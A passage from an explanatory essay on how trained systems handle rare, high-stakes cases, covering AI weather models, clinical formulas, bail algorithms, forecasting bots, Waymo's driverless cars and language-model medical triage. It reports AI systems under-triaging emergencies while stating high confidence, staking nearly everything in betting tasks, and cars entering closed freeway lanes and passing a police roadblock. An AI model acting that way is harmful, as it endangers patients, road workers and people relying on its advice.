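For heat, either HRES or the AI models have the smaller error, depending on which start from the same kind of data that the forecasts are judged against. Zhang and colleagues also found that HRES beat the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when all were judged against the HRES analysis. Shared starting data cannot explain that result, because those versions also start from ECMWF's analyses. Neither dataset is a direct measurement of the weather, so we cannot tell from the heat figures in the table which kind of model is better. The evidence against the AI models is stronger for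 wind, where HRES has the smallest error on observed records whichever dataset is used as the truth.

### Forecasting probabilities instead of averages

Three replies to Zhang and colleagues compared how well AI and physics-based weather models support statements about probability. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (June 2026) converted the single-number forecasts of HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi into probabilities. For each model and place, they used the outcomes that had followed forecasts of each size to fit a range of outcomes to every forecast, requiring only that higher forecasts imply higher outcomes. A model whose heatwave forecasts are always 3 degrees too low is not penalised, because the conversion removes the error.

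They then scored the probability each converted forecast gave to values beyond the old record. The score included every day, so missed records and false alarms both made it worse. GraphCast beat HRES for every kind of monthly record at every range from one to ten days. Its forecasts therefore contained more information about extremes than HRES's, even if the raw numbers were too mild.

This measures the potential of a forecast, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion on the same year that they scored. When they fitted it on 2018 and 2019 instead, for HRES and Pangu-Weather, the ranking for 2020 was largely the same at the hottest and coldest 1 per cent of values. Those values are well short of records. In a parallel study of 2022, they started all the models from the same data and judged them against the same data. HRES then did best at short ranges but no longer led consistently.

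Some newer AI models produce probabilities directly by generating an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts for the same day. The share of forecasts that pass a threshold gives the probability of passing it. Physics-based ensembles, which run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, have been standard for decades. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared ECMWF's physics ensemble with two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. The comparison used forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, all starting from ECMWF's analyses.

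Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble forecast, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

The physics ensemble did just as well on this measure (9 to 16 per cent) after a routine statistical correction that widened its spread. Much of its trouble was therefore overconfidence, and its equations could produce temperatures that high. But a wide enough ensemble will never miss a record, so the number of misses can't be the only test. Records happened 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble's probabilities implied before the correction, and 0.72 times as often after it. For WeatherNext 2 the ratio was 0.97, close to perfect calibration, and the model also beat the corrected physics ensemble on scores that penalise false alarms. Data from weather stations confirmed the overall result.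 Calibration can therefore extend beyond the local record, as Christiano's argument requires, at least for a kind of event that happens in many places every year.

### How far beyond the record?

Van Velthoven and colleagues, also in October 2026, studied how well models forecast events that pass the old record by larger and larger margins. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, again for 2022. They divided each margin by the normal year-to-year variation in that month's hottest, coldest or windiest moment at that place. Their main score covers both the probability and the size of a record, and counts every case.

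For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble grew with the margin above the old record. Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble at the old record and 55 to 62 per cent better at two units above it. Ten days ahead, their lead grew from 2 to 10 per cent to 26 to 46 per cent over the same range.

These figures reflect how well the models avoid false alarms more than how well they foresee disasters. Only 28 of the cases examined, each a single place and time, had heat that far beyond the record, and some of those belonged to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Part of that excess may come from a mismatch between the ensemble's climate and that of ERA5, which supplied the records. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than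 the physics ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is still valuable, because people stop responding to warnings that keep proving wrong.

The evidence that learned models can predict record-breaking events is stronger for cold. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics ensemble on the 203 cases of cold two units beyond the record. WeatherNext 2's average score on these cases was about half the physics ensemble's, where lower is better.

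The advantage shrank for wind, though one AI ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, kept its lead at every margin and forecast range. WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble, U-Cast, beat the physics ensemble in forecasts two days ahead, but were about 5 per cent worse than it ten days ahead at the largest margin. Even two days ahead, GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29 per cent worse than the physics ensemble at the old record and 36 per cent worse at two units beyond it.

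Messori and colleagues' November 2026 review still concludes that physics models do better on record-breaking events. It excludes studies not yet published in journals, including all three replies. Almost all the evaluations of record-breaking events it covers used AI models that forecast the mean. The newer results are a good reason not to extend its conclusion to AI ensembles, especially for temperature.

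### New in one place or new everywhere

The heat records that AI ensembles predicted successfully were less novel to the models than the strong cyclones that FourCastNet failed to predict. A record for one place and month can be ordinary in another place or month. The hottest March day on record in a Spanish town might be a normal March day in Morocco, or a normal May day in the same town, and a global model trains on all of these. Removing strong cyclones in every ocean from FourCastNet's training data left it with no comparable examples, whereas the version trained without them in only one ocean could learn from those in another. Similarly, in the locked-chest game, models that learned to switch tools for some obstacles usually did so for all of them.

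Missing training examples, rather than selection on extreme outcomes, explain most of the cyclone failure. The successful and failing versions of FourCastNet had the same design and loss, and were tested on the same 20 cyclones. Any tendency of mean forecasts to look too moderate on extreme days affected all versions, and even the one trained on all the data underestimated the cyclones somewhat, but the failing versions did much worse. The replies don't test whether models can predict events unlike any in their training data, since they evaluated finished models on events that may have had precedents elsewhere in that data. It therefore remains unclear whether an AI ensemble trained without strong cyclones would give any probability to a Category 5 storm.

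An event can also be familiar in some ways and new in others. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than physics models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce how sharply the temperature dropped. The meteorologists who studied the case suggested that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually move. If so, relying on typical behaviour helped them predict the timing but made them worse at predicting the unusually sharp drop.

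### Adding physics or simulated extremes

Weighting rare events more heavily cannot help when the training data contain none, so researchers have considered building known physics into the network. In a tropical cyclone, for example, the pull of the low pressure at the centre nearly balances the forces that push the rotating air outward. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. Yet the version trained on all the data still forecast strong cyclones fairly well, so Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would make up for the missing examples.

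They consider it more promising to create the examples with a physics model. Running one until it produces an extraordinary storm would take far too long. A method called rare-event sampling speeds this up by running many simulations at once, dropping those that are heading towards ordinary weather and making slightly altered copies of those that are heading towards an extreme. A fast AI model can help predict which simulations will become extreme. The resulting extremes then go into the AI model's training data. According to a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive in April 2026, as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of such events, but the release gives no details of the test behind this figure.

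Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of model, and Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains from doing so. AI models tend to be good at predicting large-scale patterns and storm paths, while physics models are often better at predicting peak intensity. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers used an AI forecast to supply the conditions at the edges of a detailed regional physics model. This extended useful forecasts of rainfall above 400 mm from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

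All of these remedies depend on having equations that still hold in unprecedented conditions. Physics models only approximate some processes, such as the formation of storm clouds, and an AI model trained on simulated extremes will learn any errors in the simulation. Someone also has to decide which kinds of extreme to simulate, and FourCastNet's good scores on everyday weather did not reveal that it was missing strong cyclones.

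## Do trained systems decide better than people, and does that hold in unusual cases?

When a learned weather model faces conditions unlike those in its training data, forecasters can fall back on the equations of atmospheric motion. Doctors, judges and drivers have no such equations, so the alternative to a trained system is usually a person. A system that does badly in unusual cases may still be the better choice if people do worse in them.

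### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which trained professionals and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The professionals combined the information in their heads, while the formulas gave each fact a fixed weight. In all but one study, the formulas did about as well as the professionals or better.

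The best-known later comparison is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), in which William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with little difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Experienced professionals did no better than novices against the formulas, and professionals did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

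Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing psychiatric patients from a personality test. Most of these formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied each clinician's method consistently.

This research included few new kinds of cases, because a formula needs many earlier outcomes to set its weights. Most of the studies also counted every error equally, so a disastrous mistake about one unusual patient would barely have affected the result.

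### The broken leg

Meehl described an obvious case for overriding a formula in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). A formula based on age, academic field and introversion gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because nobody in the hundreds of cases used to build it had one.

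A person who learns that someone has a broken leg can predict that they probably won't go to the cinema, even without data on cinema trips by people with broken legs. A broken leg is one of many injuries that stop people from getting about, and going to the cinema is one of many activities that require it. A weather model may similarly predict record rain in one place from storms elsewhere, but the person draws on knowledge from entirely outside the task.

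The broken-leg example justifies letting people override a formula only if they can tell facts that make its prediction wrong from facts that merely seem important. For a yes-or-no prediction, an override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides raise accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person disagrees with it. If a formula is right 83 per cent of the time, overriding it at random creates about five errors for every one it corrects.

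*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes a study of brain disease in which a formula was more accurate on new patients than experienced clinicians using the same test results. The clinicians were right 58 per cent of the time. When they could also see the formula's answer, they were right 75 per cent of the time, which was still less accurate than the formula alone.

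Field studies have found the same pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test, and found that hires left sooner under managers who overrode its recommendations more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

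People can also catch a system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-abuse hotline whose staff saw a computed risk score for each call. A technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score, and staff were less likely to follow these scores because they had other information about the family.

These studies mostly measure how often overrides are right, but the case for allowing overrides in high-stakes decisions depends on what they prevent. If a missed emergency is 100 times worse than a false alarm, an override that is right one time in 20 is worth making. The evidence shows that people override too often when errors are equally bad. There is much less evidence about the occasional override that averts a disaster, because such cases are too rare for a study of a few hundred decisions to include many.

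### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who sensed danger before they could explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander sees within minutes whether a floor holds, whereas someone who predicts political events years ahead has weak cues and slow feedback. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can be just as confident when neither condition holds.

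People making rare, high-stakes decisions often lack both reliable cues and feedback on their choices. A health minister facing a new disease doesn't know which early signs matter and may never learn what a different policy would have done. To learn from examples, a machine largely needs the same two things. Where people lack feedback, training labels are usually missing too, so poor human judgement in such cases is no reason to expect a trained system to do better.

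Practice can even mislead people about rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. It was the choice of 64 per cent of students who read a description of the odds, but only 28 per cent of those who learned about the options by sampling outcomes from each for as long as they liked.

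Small samples explain part of this. Someone who samples the risky option seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the big loss. A machine with the same seven samples would be just as likely to miss it. But a machine that learns from the records of a thousand hospitals has an advantage over a doctor, because a case that a doctor sees once in a career may appear in those records hundreds of times.

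### Simple rules when data are scarce

When even the pooled records contain few relevant cases, a more powerful model can do worse than a crude one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued this for decades, and he and Henry Brighton explained the reason in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) using a standard result from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

A simple rule has more bias, which is error from being too simple for the situation, but less variance, which is error from fitting chance features of a particular sample. With few examples, the lower variance can more than make up for the extra bias.

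In a 1999 study, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared methods on 20 real problems, such as judging which of two cities has more people. One method, "take the best", uses only the most reliable cue that separates the options. Multiple regression, which weighs all the cues, was right 77 per cent of the time on the data used to fit it, compared with 75 per cent for take the best. On new cases, regression fell to 68 per cent and take the best to 71.

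In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 models for spreading money across investments with the rule of dividing it equally. They found that none of the models consistently did better, and estimated that with 25 investments, the standard model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split.

A simple rule can also do better when conditions change. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's web searches and was trained mostly on winter outbreaks. It underestimated swine flu in 2009, which spread outside the usual season. Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) later tested a rule that repeats the most recent official figure, and found that it would have roughly halved Google's average error between 2007 and 2015. The rule adjusts within weeks because it uses only the latest figure. But it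 cannot predict the start of an outbreak, which is what a health service most wants to know.

### Judges and bail

Mistakes in bail decisions can do serious harm, and the decisions are common enough to study in large numbers. Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict that risk, using about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. The judges had released about 74 per cent of the defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released failed to appear.

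The main difficulty is that when the model recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what that defendant would have done if released. Researchers can't safely infer this from released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have jailed this one for something that happened in court and never entered the data. Similarly, the pneumonia records didn't show what would have happened to asthmatic patients if they had been treated differently.

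Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The model picks the 10 it rates riskiest among the lenient judges' 80, and the comparison treats them as jailed. This leaves two groups of 70 with known outcomes, one chosen partly by the model and one by the strict judges. In the study, the model's choices led to fewer missed court dates.

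The comparison tests only the model's choice of whom else to jail, not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges jail. For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded history, and they checked how the results changed if that was wrong. They estimated that the model could cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing failures to appear.

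The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released almost half of the 1 per cent whom the model rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released missed court. Such defendants are unusual for any one judge, but the dataset contains more than 7,000 of them, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

About 2 per cent of released defendants were arrested for murder, rape or robbery before trial. The researchers checked these crimes because an average over missed court dates could have hidden an increase, and found that violent crime also fell under the simulated policy. But all the cases came from one city under one set of laws, so the study doesn't show how the model would do after a change in policing or the bail system.

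### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because forecasters don't decide what happens. The platform Metaculus has compared AI systems ("bots") with its professional forecasters since 2024. Both assign probabilities to events in the coming months, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

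In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points a year before that. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the summer contest.

In the spring contest, the professionals scored better than the bots on 64 per cent of questions, but Metaculus found that the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although there were too few of each kind to be sure.

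These contests reveal very little about disasters. For a yes-or-no question, the score for the bots against the professionals is essentially

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it).

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the professionals forecast exactly that, and the bots' forecast is half that. The bots would score about 0.02 points per question lower than the professionals on average. The spring contest couldn't have detected a difference that small, because it had only 99 shared questions and a margin of error of more than 3 points either way. Yet someone who relied on the bots' forecast to decide whether to pay for protection against the catastrophe would underestimate the expected benefit by half.

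The events in these contests are new in that nobody knows their outcomes, but most are of familiar kinds, and forecasters lose only points when they are wrong. Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for winning contests, but it will also make forecasters slow to see rare departures from the status quo.

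The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar result on a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Good Judgment, which sells their services and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI whose forecasts are tied to market prices will follow the market when it overreacts to news. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026. The objection about markets is still fair for unusual events, when prices are most likely to be wrong and a forecaster who copies them adds nothing.

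People's collective forecasts have a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions on four platforms. Stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers need judgement as well as knowledge to decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement in people and AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or model described experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them. Each person or model had 40 hours of computing time on one specialised processor.

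The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt on each problem as the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, partly because results on individual problems often differed by a factor of ten or more.

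The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring version without checking this variation risks overestimating how good it is, an error known as the optimizer's curse. The error matters little when the next experiment will soon reveal it, but it would be serious in a decision that can be made only once.

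Neither the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified nor the experts' submissions contained a truly new component, so the benchmark can't show whether models or experts are better at inventing one.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their fast, clear feedback. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the scores the models saw were a reliable guide to their final result. These are close to the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein would trust a person's intuition. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the scores. Mistakes also did little harm, because a failed experiment used up computing time and the researcher could try again.

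### Betting nearly everything

Some gambling tasks in psychology test both how well players judge the odds and how much they risk. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three such tasks to 360 people, mostly students, and to five language models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

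In one task, players had to learn from experience which decks of cards paid best in the long run, and all five models did better than the people. In another, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Four of the models made more correct matches than the people did. Those four models' mistakes more often came from still applying the old rule, while the people made more random mistakes.

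In the most revealing task, players bet on which of two colours of box hid a coin. They could see all ten boxes, so they knew the odds, which ranged from 6 to 4 up to 9 to 1. They staked between 5 and 95 per cent of their points. The models almost always picked the more likely colour, while people often didn't when the odds were close. People staked about a quarter of their points at 6 to 4 and much more as the odds improved, whereas OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 staked about 90 per cent whatever the odds and had the highest scores.

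Staking the maximum every time gives the highest expected score. Suppose someone starts with 100 points and makes eight even-money bets, each with a 60 per cent chance of winning, staking 95 per cent of their points each time. Each bet raises the expected score by 19 per cent, so the average after eight bets is about 402 points. The typical player, who wins five bets and loses three, ends up with about a third of a point. The few players who win every or nearly every bet account for almost all of the average.

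This policy is right if the points are only points, and Li and colleagues use it as their standard of optimal play, but it is reckless if the points stand for a family's savings. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 may have staked so much because of how they weighed the consequences, how they judged the odds, or both. Fitting a psychological model to the choices suggested that these two took risks more readily than people did, and that all five language models treated likely outcomes as even likelier than they were. The average score would not reveal either fault. The failure to adjust the amount staked is more notable because the task involved nothing new and no real losses, though newer models might do better. Tests of language models on medical triage and war games examine how they weigh consequences when more is at stake.

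### Driverless cars

Driverless cars make millions of high-stakes decisions on the same roads as human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest US fleet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

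The results behind that average varied widely by city. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though that figure is based on few miles. The whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles.

Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (roughly 185, where human drivers would have had about 1,026) and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Although these are the company's own figures, the difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Deaths alone are harder to compare because, at the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

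Waymo's driverless cars have had more trouble in situations where the normal rules of the road don't apply. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet to change the software after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). CBS News reported that some of the cars had passed ramp-closure signs.

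*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The day after the last one, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. In November it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars, one over closed lanes and the other over cars failing to stay stopped when police directed them by hand.

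Passing a slow vehicle is a good rule on nearly every freeway trip. A human driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock can still work out what a row of police cars is doing, much as the sociologist can work out how a broken leg changes a professor's plans for the evening. In the incident, the car appears to have misjudged the situation, but it would have behaved the same way if it had recognised the roadblock and given too little weight to obeying it.

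None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't appear in a comparison of crashes. They might have been excluded anyway, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. The incidents show that cars with a very low injury rate can still repeatedly make an error that puts road workers in danger. They don't show that the cars do worse than people in closed lanes, which would require knowing how often human drivers enter them.

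Repairs have not always worked either. Federal regulators are investigating a software update that was meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. According to the online registry The Machine Record, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the update. KataGo's developers trained it on examples of one dangerous ring of stones, but attackers found others.

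Waymo has so far dealt with closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways while it works on the software. This restricts the system to conditions it handles well, which is sensible for a taxi company because it can turn down trips. An emergency department doesn't have that option, since it cannot turn away the patients who are least like those it has treated before.

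## How do language models weigh the stakes in medical and military decisions?

Millions of people now use a chatbot that advises them whether to go to an emergency department. Researchers can ask a language model how likely an emergency is and, separately, what the patient should do. Comparing the two answers helps to show whether a bad decision comes from misjudging how likely an emergency is or from weighing the consequences badly.

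The link between the two answers is the cost ratio, R, which sets the threshold for going to hospital at 1 / (1 + R), or about 17 per cent when R is 5. The formula also works in reverse. A model that sends patients to hospital only when it puts the probability above t is behaving as though

R = (1 − t) / t.

If a model recommends emergency care only when it estimates at least an 80 per cent chance of an emergency, it treats a missed emergency as a quarter as bad as a wasted trip, even if nobody chose that ratio.

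### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how soon to see a doctor. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to care, such as a lack of insurance. The service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

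In 64 of the 960 responses, the patient clearly needed the emergency department. ChatGPT Health told 33 of these patients (51.6 per cent) to see a doctor within a day or two. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it told 65 per cent to see a doctor and none to go to the emergency department. When physicians considered either of the two most urgent options acceptable, it chose the less urgent one 73 per cent of the time.

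The 64 emergencies came from only four written cases of either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the service's response mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The service made no such errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to develop. The 51.6 per cent error rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of emergencies it would miss among ordinary users.

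A separate safeguard, a banner with a crisis line's number, was also erratic. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal test results.

### Wrong probabilities or wrong priorities?

Yamin and colleagues reused these cases to find out why a model might miss an emergency. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation, and whether the patient should seek it in another.

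The models were good at telling emergencies from other cases, with AUROC scores between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When the researchers also counted borderline cases as emergencies, the main models scored between 0.88 and 0.94.

How many patients a model sends to hospital depends on its threshold as well as on how well it ranks them. ChatGPT Health had sent 48 per cent of the emergencies and about 10 per cent of the other patients. With no instructions about priorities, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 sent 94 to 100 per cent of the emergencies and 12 to 28 per cent of the others.

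Suppose one system misses 33 of the 64 emergencies and sends 51 of the 512 other patients to hospital, roughly as ChatGPT Health did. Another misses 2 emergencies and sends 102 of the others. The second system catches 31 more emergencies but causes 51 more unnecessary trips, so it is better for anyone who considers a missed emergency more than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Hospital protocols for stroke and sepsis accept false alarms to avoid missing cases, which implies a higher ratio.

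Yamin and colleagues worked out the cost ratio that best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it stated. All the models were cautious by default, but the ratios differed widely between models, and even between levels of reasoning in the same model. A hospital that installs a model without stating a ratio therefore accepts the model's default, which is hard to predict.

The researchers then stated the ratio in the prompt, using seven values from 1:100 to 100:1. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely over most of the range when they could reason before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not as far as instructed, especially at the extremes. Falling somewhat short at the extremes may be desirable, since a model that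 followed a ratio of 1:100 exactly would keep a patient at home despite a 98 per cent chance of an emergency.

A hospital can change a capable language model's priorities with a sentence, without retraining it. This is an advantage over the models in the locked-chest game, whose switching point came from training on one set of payoffs. But someone has to know the right ratio, and the decision has to be simple enough for one ratio to describe.

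The reanalysis only partly explains ChatGPT Health's errors. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, yet it caught fewer emergencies than a fixed threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have with the same number of false alarms. No weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms can account for that gap. The researchers also couldn't test the service itself, because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. The 64 clear emergencies cover only two conditions, so the AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 may not hold for others.

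Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has misjudged the probability or misweighed the stakes. Suppose a model follows a ratio of 5 exactly and sends every patient whose probability it puts above 17 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the patients at that threshold really have an emergency, the model acts as though the ratio were 19. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could correct for this by choosing the threshold that works best on a sample of its own reviewed cases. This works only while new patients resemble those in the sample, so it helps least with an unfamiliar disease.

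### The effect of the answer format

Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, using only the information in the message and without asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these restrictions matter in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They used six other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.

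On the four emergency cases, these models gave advice that was not urgent enough 17 per cent of the time with the original prompt. When the patient described the same facts in everyday language, the figure was 50 per cent if the model replied freely and 21 per cent if it had to answer by choosing a letter. Every error in the free replies was advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. In 60 per cent of free replies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report, which a real patient could have answered.

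In an earlier experiment, the researchers used their own asthma case and found that free replies helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could reply freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. So the format can have a large effect, but that effect depends on the model and the case.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in their basic versions, which lacked the added reassurance or obstacles. This comparison makes the service look more reliable than it was, because it got one of the two asthma cases right in only 1 of 16 versions, which happened to be the basic one. Across both asthma cases, 28 of its 32 responses were wrong, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

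Later models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. In 50 responses from each model to high-risk cases, the advice was not urgent enough in 8 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's, 16 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22 per cent of Grok 4.1's.

A model's stated confidence may not help a patient spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 96 per cent of all answers, so the rating was almost no help in telling correct answers from errors.

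### Simulated nuclear crises

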